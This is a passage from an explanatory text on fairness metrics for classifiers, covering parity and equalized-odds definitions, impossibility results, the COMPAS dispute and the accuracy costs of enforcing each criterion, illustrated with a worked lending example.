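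The sign of a reported difference can also be ambiguous. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (Arthur, Yussif and colleagues, 2026) reports an EOD (here, equal opportunity difference) of −.217 on census income data with sex as the protected attribute. One of the paper's formulas takes an absolute value, so it cannot produce a negative result. Another subtracts the privileged group's true positive rate from the unprivileged group's, so −.217 would mean that women's rate is 21.7 percentage points below men's. But according to the paper's guide to reading the result, a negative value means that the unprivileged group has the higher rate, which would imply that the classifier favoured women.

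Some papers avoid these problems with clearer notation. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses "EOpp" for the signed equal opportunity difference and specifies that a positive value means Group 0 has the larger rate. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses "EqOdd" and "EqOpp", and defines "EqOdd" as the largest gap across all pairs of groups and both outcomes.

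"AOD", for average odds difference, is ambiguous too. The formula in *FairRF* averages the signed gaps, while the one that Li and colleagues print averages their absolute values. For V and W, the first would give 0 and the second .10. Taking the absolute value of the signed average would not fix this, because the gaps have already cancelled.

Before comparing an EOD or AOD across papers, a reader should therefore check whether each formula includes both rates, how it combines them, and whether it takes absolute values before averaging. The order of subtraction also matters for a signed figure, and the choice of which outcome to code as 1 matters for an equal opportunity difference. If a paper gives T and F for each group, the reader can calculate whichever version they need.

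## Why both gaps can rarely be zero

When groups repay at different rates, the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference can both be zero only if the lender approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate. This follows from the identity s = bT + (1 − b)F, where s is a group's approval rate, b is its repayment rate, and T and F are the approval rates for its members who would repay and who would default.

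### Splitting the parity gap

Take two groups, 0 and 1, and imagine a third with group 1's base rate and group 0's true and false positive rates. Its selection rate would be b₁T₀ + (1 − b₁)F₀. Group 0 differs from it only in base rate, so the difference between their selection rates is (b₀ − b₁)(T₀ − F₀). Group 1 differs from it only in T and F, which makes a difference of b₁(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − b₁)(F₀ − F₁). Adding the two steps gives

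**s₀ − s₁ = (b₀ − b₁)(T₀ − F₀) + b₁(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − b₁)(F₀ − F₁).**

With P as group 0 and R as group 1, this is

.275 = .25 × .60 + .25 × .20 + .75 × .10 = .15 + .05 + .075.

If the lender had the same error rates for R as for P, it would accept 80 of the 100 applicants in R who would repay and 60 of the 300 who would not. R's selection rate would rise from .225 to .35, which would reduce the gap by .125 and leave a gap of .15. So .125 of the original gap comes from the lender's different error rates, and .15 comes from the groups' different base rates.

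The split depends on which imaginary group we use. If it has P's base rate and R's true and false positive rates, the base-rate part is .125 and the error-rate part is .15. Anyone who reports how much of a gap is due to base rates should therefore say which imaginary group they used. The choice doesn't matter for P and Q because their base rates are equal, so the whole difference of .10 comes from error rates.

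### The smallest possible total

If equalized odds holds, the last two terms disappear and the parity gap is (b₀ − b₁)(T − F). It is zero only if the base rates are equal or T equals F. When T equals F, people who would repay are as likely to get a loan as people who would not, as in a lottery. The gap is largest when prediction is perfect, because T − F is then 1.

The same equation limits how small the two differences can be when neither is zero. Rearranged, it gives

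(b₀ − b₁)(T₀ − F₀) = (s₀ − s₁) − [b₁(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − b₁)(F₀ − F₁)].

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, so it cannot be larger in size than the bigger of them, which is the equalized odds difference. Therefore

**demographic parity difference + equalized odds difference ≥ |b₀ − b₁| × |T₀ − F₀|.**

For P and R, the total is .275 + .20 = .475, and the minimum is .15. The lender could greatly reduce both differences without changing its decisions about P, but it could not eliminate both. Suppose it gave R's applicants the same rates as P's, then raised both of R's rates by some amount x. The equalized odds difference would be x and the parity difference would be .15 − x, so reducing one would increase the other by the same amount. At x = .15, R would have T = .95, F = .35 and a selection rate of .50, the same as P's. Whether the lender can reach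 those rates depends on how well its score ranks R's applicants.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version of this bound and show how to reach it. They start with a rule that satisfies equalized odds, then give a random share of people a fixed answer regardless of their features. If a lender with T = .80 and F = .20 in both groups refused a random half of all applicants and applied its rule to the rest, its rates would fall to .40 and .10. The parity gap between P and R would shrink from .15 to .075 and equalized odds would still hold, but the decisions would carry half as much information about repayment.

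Matsui Smola and Smola used three datasets, with base-rate gaps of .199 for income between men and women, .132 for reoffending between Black and white defendants, and .086 for income between white and non-white Californians. For a classifier with T − F = .60, the two fairness differences would have to total at least .12, .08 and .05, respectively. Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three kinds of method that try to remove group information from the data. Most of the resulting classifiers had larger fairness differences than the bound required for the predictive signal they kept.

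The bound applies to the worst-case form of the equalized odds difference, but not to the mean of the two error-rate gaps or to equal opportunity, which ignores false positives. If the lender accepted 80% of R's repayers and 40% of its non-repayers, R's selection rate would be .25 × .80 + .75 × .40 = .50. Demographic parity and equal opportunity would then both hold exactly between P and R. The false positive rates would still differ, at .20 in P and .40 in R, but the mean of the two error-rate gaps would be only .10.

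Unequal base rates rule out some combinations of fairness measures but not others. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven measures for two groups and found twelve combinations that can hold exactly, but not if any other measure from the seven is added. Five combinations contain three measures and the other seven contain two.

### A mortgage example

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak derive the same condition from an ROC plot. The points that give a group the same selection rate lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/b, which is −1 for P and −3 for R. Demographic parity requires each group to be on its line for the same selection rate s, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so they must be where the two lines cross. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross only once, where T and F both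 equal s. This point is on the diagonal, where a classifier does no better than chance.

In their example, a bank receives 8,000 mortgage applications and uses a classifier to choose which ones to investigate further. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers. In the test data, 2,000 of the experienced workers and 200 of the young ones repaid on time, so the base rates are .33 and .10. The table gives the bank's rates at four possible operating points, with the experienced workers' rate first in each cell.

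| Point | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .30 and .30 | .30 and .30 | .30 and .30 |
| B | .70 and .70 | .30 and .30 | .43 and .34 |
| C | .70 and .70 | .10 and .26 | .30 and .30 |
| D | .45 and .80 | .30 and .30 | .35 and .35 |

Only point A satisfies both criteria, but there the bank's selection is no better than random, and it rejects 70% of the people who would repay. Point B satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap is .23 × .40 ≈ .09, as the formula predicts. At points C and D, the bank selects both groups at the same rate, but its error rates differ between them. At C it selects 26% of the young workers who would not repay and 10% of the experienced ones. At D it selects 45% of the experienced workers who would repay and 80% of the young ones.

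Bargh and colleagues advise anyone who relies on demographic parity to examine the base rates first, in audits where nobody knows the true outcomes and only selection rates can be compared. An auditor who saw only the last column would pass C and D and fail B, even though B is the useful classifier with equal error rates. The researchers criticise a framework for assessing risk profiling from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights because it recommends a parity check without explicitly mentioning false positive or false negative rates. They also point out that B's gap comes from the people the bank applies the model to. The gap would appear even if the model ignored age, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

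The advice is hard to follow when outcomes are missing, because the base rates can't be calculated, but a rough estimate of them from another source can help. Under equalized odds, the parity gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap, since T − F is never more than 1. The lender's parity gap between P and R is .275 and the base-rate gap is .25, so an auditor who knew only those two numbers could conclude that the error rates differ.

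### Equal precision and calibration

Equalized odds also conflicts with criteria that start from the decision or score and ask what happened afterwards. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of accepted applicants who would repay. It is 400/500 = .80 for P and 60/90 = .67 for R. The odds that an accepted applicant repays are

[b/(1 − b)] × (T/F),

which is 1 × 4 = 4 for P and ⅓ × 6 = 2 for R. If equalized odds holds, T/F is the same in both groups, and the odds among accepted applicants differ by the same factor as the odds in the groups as a whole. For P and R that factor is 3. Giving R's applicants P's rates would lower R's precision from .67 to .57 (80 of 140), so removing one gap would widen the other.

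Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that equal precision and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ, apart from degenerate cases such as a decision with no false positives. Two of the three rates (precision, true positive rate and false positive rate) can still match. If the lender accepted 80 of R's repayers and only 20 of its 300 non-repayers, R would match P's precision of .80 and true positive rate of .80, but its false positive rate would be .07 against P's .20. The lender would need a score that separated repayers from non-repayers much better in R than in P.

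*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) presents a parallel result for scores, a conflict between calibration and "balance". A score is calibrated within a group if, for instance, 70% of the group's members with a score of .7 have the outcome. Balance requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in every group. It is equalized odds with average scores in place of acceptance rates.

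The identity gives a short proof that the two conflict. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. It is also a weighted average of m₁, the mean score of people with label 1, and m₀, the mean score of people with label 0. If both groups share m₁ and m₀, then

b₀ − b₁ = (b₀ − b₁)(m₁ − m₀).

When base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with label 1 must score 1 and everyone else 0. If the scores are less than perfect, the difference is below 1 and the average score can't match the base rate in both groups. For example, if m₁ = .80 and m₀ = .20 in both groups, P's average score would be .50, the same as its base rate, but R's would be .35, above its base rate of .25.

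Perfect prediction therefore ends the conflict between equalized odds and calibration, but it makes the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity as large as it can be. A lottery satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but its precision in each group equals that group's base rate, so precision differs between groups when base rates do. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. When base rates differ, a calibrated score has a different average in each group, so it cannot have the same distribution in both.

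### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium- or high-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low-risk scores. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups.

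Both sides could be right about their own figures. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, COMPAS could have met both standards only by predicting perfectly. Chouldechova also showed how a tool with unequal error rates can lead to harsher treatment of one group even when its predictions are equally reliable for both.

Demographic parity had very little to do with the error-rate gap in COMPAS. If a low-risk rating is the favourable decision and not reoffending is label 1, T is .77 for white defendants and .55 for Black defendants, F is .48 and .28, and the equalized odds difference is about .21. The base-rate gap of .132 contributes only about .132 × .29 ≈ .04 to the parity gap, and unequal error rates add about .20. This calculation is rough because the error rates and the base-rate gap come from slightly different selections of the same records. Under the bound, COMPAS could have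 had much smaller gaps on both measures at its existing level of accuracy, but calibration prevented this.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing mistake left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's data, giving a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This distorted precision, which depends on the base rate. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each uses only people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore largely holds, but figures on the reliability of the ratings need more care.

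### When approximate versions can hold together

Few auditors insist on a gap of exactly zero. If an auditor accepts up to .05 on each measure, the demographic parity and equalized odds differences can total .10, and the bound requires only that |b₀ − b₁| × |T₀ − F₀| be no more than .10. Every classifier meets this condition when the base-rate gap is .10 or less. In the COMPAS data, where the base-rate gap is .132, T − F can be as high as .76, far above anything COMPAS achieved. For P and R, T − F can be at most .40, so the lender would have to lower it from the current .60.

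Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, tried to reduce the gaps between groups in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to .05 simultaneously. Their method starts with a trained classifier and finds which pairs of true and false positive rates it can reach in each group. It then selects the most accurate combination that meets the targets, and achieves those rates by choosing randomly from a set of thresholds and randomly overriding some decisions.

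They tested it on the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a set of American survey records on income, with five groups. The table compares it with the unadjusted classifier and with an earlier method that enforces only demographic parity. The last gap is in the false omission rate, the share of people with a decision of 0 whose label is 1. None of the methods in the table tried to control this gap.

| | Selection rate gap | T gap | F gap | Precision gap | False omission gap | Accuracy |
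|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unadjusted | .28 | .27 | .19 | .07 | .03 | .68 |
| COMPAS, parity only | .06 | .04 | .03 | .15 | .09 | .67 |
| COMPAS, four targets | .05 | .03 | .05 | .07 | .15 | .61 |
| ACSIncome, unadjusted | .25 | .24 | .09 | .23 | .08 | .79 |
| ACSIncome, parity only | .06 | .07 | .09 | .35 | .15 | .78 |
| ACSIncome, four targets | .05 | .05 | .03 | .07 | .23 | .69 |

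On COMPAS, enforcing demographic parity alone also removed most of the error-rate gaps and lowered accuracy by one point. However, it doubled the precision gap, and bringing that gap back down to .07 lowered accuracy by another six points. This fits the arithmetic above, since demographic parity and equalized odds are nearly compatible on these data, while equal precision conflicts with both.

With four targets, the average precision gap was .07 on both datasets, slightly above the target of .05. Jiang and Dobriban count this as meeting the target because it is within two standard deviations. They also report that the method intervened in only about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of ACSIncome decisions. These figures cannot include every change from the original classifier, since changing 3% of decisions could not lower accuracy by ten points.

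Meanwhile, the false omission gap grew on both datasets. To control it on ACSIncome along with the gaps in precision and true positive rate, the researchers had to loosen the tolerance to .10. All three gaps were then about .11, but the selection rate gap rose to .48 and the false positive gap to .57.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners often accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, and they test how much such a margin helps in equalizing false positive rates, false negative rates and precision. They did not include demographic parity. They used a solver to count the possible combinations of rates on a grid, and the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

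With accuracy in place of precision, they derived a formula for the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that remain open:

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²,

where γ is the tolerance and ε is the base-rate gap. (It applies when ε is at least 2γ.) At a tolerance of .05, the share is 100% for a base-rate gap of .10 and 75% for a gap of .20. Many of those pairs belong to poor classifiers, so this measures what the arithmetic allows, and says nothing about which rates a lender could reach with its data.

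Bell and colleagues then tested 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute from five real datasets. For each one, they checked whether they could select a given number of people, 70% of whom had the outcome, and satisfy all three fairness constraints. Only three combinations had no solution for any number of people. With a 5% margin, solutions were common when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. Solutions were also more common when base rates were near one half, precision was higher, or fewer people were selected.

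The size of the base-rate gap alone did not reliably predict whether a solution existed. In records of commuting times in New York, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and solutions existed for selection rates from 5% to 55%. In results from a Ukrainian language exam, base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and there was no solution. The exam gap was smaller in percentage points but large in relative terms, since the boys' rate was more than twice the girls'.

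These experiments show that a suitable set of people exists, but finding it is harder. The solver chose people using their true outcomes, whereas a lender has to choose before it knows who will repay. Jiang and Dobriban make this objection, noting that the result assumes a classifier that can assign any combination of labels to the test set. Bell and colleagues leave finding such models to later work.

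## What it costs to enforce each criterion

A lender who changes decisions to close a gap between groups usually makes more mistakes. The increase depends on the criterion and on whether the lender can tell which applicants were borderline. Between groups P and R, closing either gap by changing decisions at random lowers accuracy by nearly six percentage points. If the lender had a score that ranked applicants equally well within both groups, closing the demographic parity gap would lower accuracy by about three points, and closing the equalized odds gap would lower it by less than one.

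The calculations below leave out group Q. The lender decides correctly for 1,130 of the 1,400 applicants in P and R, an accuracy of 80.7%.

### Demographic parity with perfect predictions

A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would accept 500 of P's 1,000 applicants and 100 of R's 400, leaving a parity gap of .25. The lender could close the gap only by making errors on purpose, and would make the fewest by accepting another 100 people in R, none of whom would repay. Those 100 errors among 1,400 applicants would lower overall accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. All of them would fall in R, where accuracy would drop from 100% to 75%.

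Errors in R are cheaper because R is smaller. Each one moves R's selection rate by 1/400, while an error in P moves P's rate by only 1/1,000, so closing the gap from P's side would take 250 errors. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, prove the general rule. For two groups of sizes n₀ and n₁, and n people in all, the smallest possible loss is

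**accuracy lost = [min(n₀, n₁)/n] × reduction in the parity gap.**

For P and R, this is (400/1,400) × .25 = .071. The relationship is linear, so halving the gap costs half as much.

If a bank can lend only a fixed amount and must keep the number of approvals the same, each extra approval in R requires a refusal in P. The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed then becomes 2(n₀/n)(n₁/n). Each swap causes two errors and closes the gap by 1/1,000 + 1/400 = .0035, so the bank needs about 71 swaps, which lower accuracy by 10.2 points.

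Both rates are highest when the groups are the same size, at half a percentage point of accuracy lost for each percentage point of the gap closed. If one group makes up only 1% of applicants, closing even a large gap barely changes overall accuracy.

### Random changes and changes guided by a score

Real classifiers make mistakes, so some of the decisions changed to reach demographic parity become correct. Kamiran and Calders show that if a classifier has accuracy a and the decisions to change are chosen at random within a group, the expected loss in accuracy is the perfect classifier's loss multiplied by 2a − 1. The loss is therefore zero for a classifier no better than a coin toss, and it rises toward the perfect classifier's loss as prediction improves.

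For the lender, the formula predicts an accuracy loss of .614 × .286 × .275, or 4.8 points, but the true loss is higher. To match P's selection rate of .50, the lender has to accept 110 of the 310 people it refused in R. If it picks them at random, about 14 would repay and 96 would not, and accuracy would fall by 5.8 points to 74.9%. The formula underestimates the loss because it assumes that the changed decisions were right 81% of the time, the lender's overall accuracy, but 87% of its refusals in R were right.

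If the lender has a score, it can preserve more accuracy by lowering R's cutoff than by choosing at random, because it then accepts the highest-scoring people among those it had refused. Suppose this brought R to a true positive rate of .95 and a false positive rate of .35, which also gives a selection rate of .50. The 110 new borrowers would then include 35 who repay, and accuracy would fall by only 2.9 points. The first few changes reduce accuracy the least, because people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to repay as people just above it. Kamiran and Calders tested three kinds of classifier on census income data and found that separate cutoffs for each group lost considerably less accuracy than random changes did.

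The best pair of cutoffs has a simple form, which Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, take from earlier work. With equal error costs and no fairness constraint, a lender should accept anyone whose probability of repaying is at least one half. Under demographic parity, the cutoff becomes

- ½ + λ/(2π) in the group with the higher selection rate, and
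- ½ − λ/(2π) in the other group,

where π is the group's share of all applicants and λ is a number that the lender raises until the gap is small enough. P has 2.5 times as many applicants as R, so R's cutoff moves 2.5 times as far. If P's rises from .50 to .54, R's falls to .40. For equal opportunity, the size of the adjustment depends on each group's share of repayers instead.

These rules require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. Kamiran and Calders object that this use of the attribute can amount to reverse discrimination, for which a decision-maker may be legally accountable. They treat the two-cutoff solution as a theoretical limit and develop methods that use the attribute only in training. One method, "massaging", ranks the training records by their probability of a favourable label. It then switches the labels of the highest-ranked unfavourable records in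 the disadvantaged group and an equal number of the lowest-ranked favourable records in the other group, until both groups have the same base rate.

In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) tested massaging on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. None of the classifiers below used sex as an input.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy after massaging | Parity gap | Parity gap after massaging |
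|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 83.5% | .176 | .069 |
| Decision tree | 85.0% | 83.5% | .179 | .061 |
| Naive Bayes | 81.4% | 81.5% | .109 | .068 |

Logistic regression lost 1.4 points. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, random changes would have lost about 2.5 points to reduce the gap by the same amount.

Žliobaitė also warns against comparing raw accuracies when classifiers accept different shares of people. A lender that refused everyone in P and R would have no parity gap and still be right 57% of the time. Žliobaitė recommends Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier improves on random decisions with the same acceptance rate. It is 0 for random decisions and 1 for perfect ones. Massaging lowered logistic regression's kappa from .566 to .539, which is still a small loss.

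### Adjusting decisions to meet equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to meet equalized odds without retraining the classifier. The lender keeps its original decisions but overrides some of them at random, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. Let p be the probability of approving someone the lender had accepted, and q the probability of approving someone it had refused. A group's new rates are

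T′ = pT + q(1 − T) and F′ = pF + q(1 − F).

On an ROC plot, the rates a group can reach fill a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone; (F, T), where it keeps its decisions; (1, 1), where it approves everyone; and (1 − F, 1 − T), where it reverses every decision. To meet equalized odds, the lender has to choose one point that lies in both parallelograms and move both groups to it.

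With two groups there are four unknowns, a p and a q for each. The new rates and the expected number of errors are all linear in these unknowns, so the lender can find the best values by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If both kinds of error cost the same, it minimises

800F′ + 600(1 − T′),

since P and R together have 800 applicants who would not repay and 600 who would.

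The solution is the point where the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross. P's upper edge is the line T = 4F from (0, 0) to (.20, .80), and R's is the line T = .556 + .444F from (.10, .60) to (1, 1). They cross at F = .156 and T = .625.

To reach that point, the lender keeps a random 78% of its acceptances in P and refuses everyone else there. In R, it keeps all its acceptances and approves a random 6.25% of the people it had refused. Accuracy falls from 80.7% to 75.0%, and a parity gap of .117 remains.

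Nearly all of the loss falls on P. About 88 people in P who would have repaid lose their loans, while only two or three repayers in R gain one. The lender's decisions for R contain too little information to raise R's true positive rate to .80 without many more false positives, so the solution with the smallest loss is to make its decisions about P worse.

Enforcing equal opportunity reduces accuracy only slightly less here. The lender could keep its decisions for R unchanged and reject a random quarter of the people it had accepted in P, which would lower P's true positive rate to .60 and overall accuracy to 75.4%.

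The solution for equalized odds also depends on what each error costs. It stays the same as long as a bad loan costs between a third and three times as much as a missed good loan. If a bad loan costs more than three times as much, the cheapest way to satisfy equalized odds with these decisions is to refuse everyone.

### Using the score instead of the decisions

A lender with a score has more options, since it can choose any point on a group's ROC curve by moving the cutoff. It can also reach points between two places on the curve by using two cutoffs, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between. Equalized odds requires a point that lies on or below every group's curve, so the group whose applicants are hardest to predict limits the result for everyone. Equal opportunity needs no randomness, because the lender can find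 a cutoff in each group that gives the same true positive rate.

If P and R share one ROC curve, the lender can satisfy equalized odds without randomness either. It lowers R's cutoff until R has the same true positive rate (.80) and false positive rate (.20) as P. The lender then approves 20 more good borrowers and 30 more bad ones, and accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

The table compares these options. The last two rows assume a shared curve that passes through the points (.20, .80) and (.35, .95).

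| | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 80.7% | .275 | .20 |
| Parity, random changes | 74.9% | 0 | .219 |
| Equalized odds, random changes | 75.0% | .117 | 0 |
| Parity, new cutoff for R | 77.9% | 0 | .15 |
| Equalized odds, new cutoff for R | 80.0% | .15 | 0 |

With random changes, enforcing either criterion loses almost the same number of points. Parity gives loans to 110 more people in R, most of whom would default, and slightly widens the equalized odds difference. Equalized odds takes loans away from 109 people in P, most of whom would repay. With a good score, enforcing equalized odds loses far fewer points than enforcing parity. A perfect score would satisfy equalized odds without losing any points, but parity would still lose 7.1.

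Requiring equalized odds and near-parity together lowers accuracy more than requiring either alone. Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018), in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*, work out how informative a classifier can be if it satisfies equalized odds exactly and the lower selection rate is at least a given fraction of the higher one. For base rates of .50 and .25 and a fraction of .8, T can be at most 2.33 times F, compared with 4 times F at the equalized odds solution for P and R. If the lender could use only its original decisions and random changes to them, its best option would be T = .69 and F = .29, with an accuracy of 69.7%.

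Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when the lender can no longer improve its data or features. They prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy equalized odds. Even the best such decisions may be poor if one group's outcomes are hard to predict.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues also used their 2003 credit scores for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers to estimate the cost in profit. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. Under that assumption, lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would not.

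They calculated the most profitable cutoffs under five rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| No constraint, with a separate cutoff for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind, with one cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs almost nothing, but among borrowers who would not default, it leaves Black borrowers much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers. Demographic parity reverses this gap.

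Equalized odds costs over twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalized odds rules this out, since it would give white defaulters a lower chance of a loan than defaulters in other groups. The lender has to treat every group's scores as if they were no more informative than those of the hardest group to predict, so it becomes more cautious with everyone.

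Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this cost. A lender that maximises profit has little reason to study a small group whose repayment it predicts badly, so members who would repay may be refused loans. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, the lender loses money until it improves its predictions for that group, which it is able to do.

The percentages depend on how the researchers defined a bad borrower. They counted default on any account, not just the new loan, partly because the higher default rate showed the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The ordering of the rules is more informative than the exact profits, because a lender with different costs or more accurate credit scores would get different figures.

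### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies usually report lost accuracy instead of lost profit, and their estimates range from zero to about 16 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers enforced the criterion and what they compared the result with.

One common approach is to add a penalty during training, so the model minimises its prediction error plus a multiple of the gap between groups. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared five penalties on a small neural network, averaging over ten runs. The table shows the effect of the simplest, which penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions. Adult is the census income data described earlier, and all figures are in percentage points.

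| Data and attribute | Accuracy lost | Parity gap, before and after | True positive rate gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 3.2 | 16.5 → 1.3 | 8.4 → 20.2 |
| Adult, race | 0.8 | 13.5 → 2.5 | 9.3 → 2.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.7 | 13.2 → 5.8 | 11.4 → 6.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.0 | 17.2 → 8.7 | 19.4 → 7.0 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 0.7 | 10.3 → 1.0 | 2.1 → 5.4 |
| ACSIncome, race | 0.0 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 7.4 → 4.5 |

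Accuracy never fell by more than about three points, but reducing the parity gap for sex more than doubled the gap in true positive rates on both income datasets. Equalizing selection rates had a similar side effect in Verwer and Calders's census experiment.

The side effect depends on the penalty. Liu and colleagues' own penalty compares the whole distribution of predictions in each group, not just the averages. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, reduced the parity gap to 2.4 points, and cut the true positive rate gap by 73%.

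Tabular foundation models train once on a large number of tables and then make predictions for a new table from labelled examples, with no further training, so a user cannot add a penalty for a particular task. Kenfack and colleagues therefore put the fairness objective into the original training. Their model, FairTFM, has a second output that predicts the protected attribute, and the model is trained to make that prediction fail. A weight sets the strength of this objective. The table gives averages over their 120 survey tasks.

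| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a leading tabular model | .770 | .121 | .145 |
| XGBoost | .744 | .116 | .144 |
| Logistic regression | .728 | .107 | .134 |
| FairTFM, weight 0.7 | .729 | .077 | .098 |
| FairTFM, weight 25 | .688 | .059 | .072 |

In the lighter setting, FairTFM is 4.1 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, 1.5 points less accurate than XGBoost, and no less accurate than logistic regression. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fairness objective, because FairTFM uses a deliberately small network. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained the same network on the same data without the fairness components and compared the two versions on ten tasks. With a weight of 0.7, FairTFM was almost as accurate as the unconstrained version and had smaller fairness gaps. With a weight of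 25, it was clearly less accurate. The smaller network therefore probably accounts for most of the 4.1-point difference from TabPFNv2.5.

Adjustments made after training have produced some of the largest losses in accuracy. In *CAFP* (2026), equalized odds post-processing lowered accuracy on COMPAS from 66.5%, for unadjusted logistic regression, to about 62%. A method that changed only the least certain decisions kept accuracy above 65% for logistic regression, which is consistent with the argument about borderline cases.

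In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool to data from seven sources. On law school records, enforcing demographic parity cut the gap by 96 to 97% for all three models tested. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for a random forest. On COMPAS and a national sample of income records, no model lost more than 3.5 points.

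The two large losses combine the effect of parity with the effect of changing how thresholds were chosen. Narla's original models used the standard threshold, but the tool chose new thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which weights the accuracy for each outcome equally, even if one outcome is rare. Maximising balanced accuracy can change decisions drastically even without a fairness constraint. On one set of consumer loans, the share of borrowers a model predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. As Narla acknowledges, separating the two effects would require a version that maximised balanced accuracy without the constraint, which the study did not include.

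A method can also lose more accuracy than the criterion requires. Sharma and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error for each size of gap, using only people's groups and their probabilities of having the outcome. They compared this minimum with the results of four methods on synthetic data, labelled photographs and the Adult data. Three of the methods made more errors than the estimated minimum, and many of their results stayed above it even when the constraint was too loose to matter. The fourth, MIFPO, was often below the minimum because it calculates a different, more optimistic bound. For the Adult data, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate that model is.

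These results suggest that large reductions in the parity gap often lower accuracy by zero to three points on the standard datasets. Jiang and Dobriban's results for parity alone also fit this range. Larger losses are possible, but it helps to check first whether the study also changed the model, the threshold rule or the number of people accepted.

### When the test labels are biased

All these measurements treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a fairer classifier can appear less accurate than it is.

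Suppose that 100 of the 300 people in R recorded as non-repayers would in fact repay. R's true base rate is then .50, the same as P's. A lender who predicted the true outcomes perfectly would accept half of each group and satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the records, 100 of those predictions would be wrong, giving an accuracy of 92.9%, while a lender who reproduced the records would score 100%. An analyst relying on the records would wrongly conclude that parity lowers accuracy by 7.1 percentage points.

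*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same argument, citing 2019 work by Wick and colleagues, and concludes that biased labels make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict more than they do. One of its examples is COMPAS, where researchers had to use re-arrest within two years as a substitute for reoffending.

Biased labels can make equalized odds look easier to satisfy than it is. The lender who reproduces the records has an equalized odds difference of zero when measured against those records. But that lender accepts only half of the people in R who would repay and all of those in P, so the true difference is .50. The lender who predicts the true outcomes appears to violate equalized odds, with a false positive rate of .33 in R and 0 in P. Hardt and colleagues warn that their criterion needs a reliable outcome measure for this reason.

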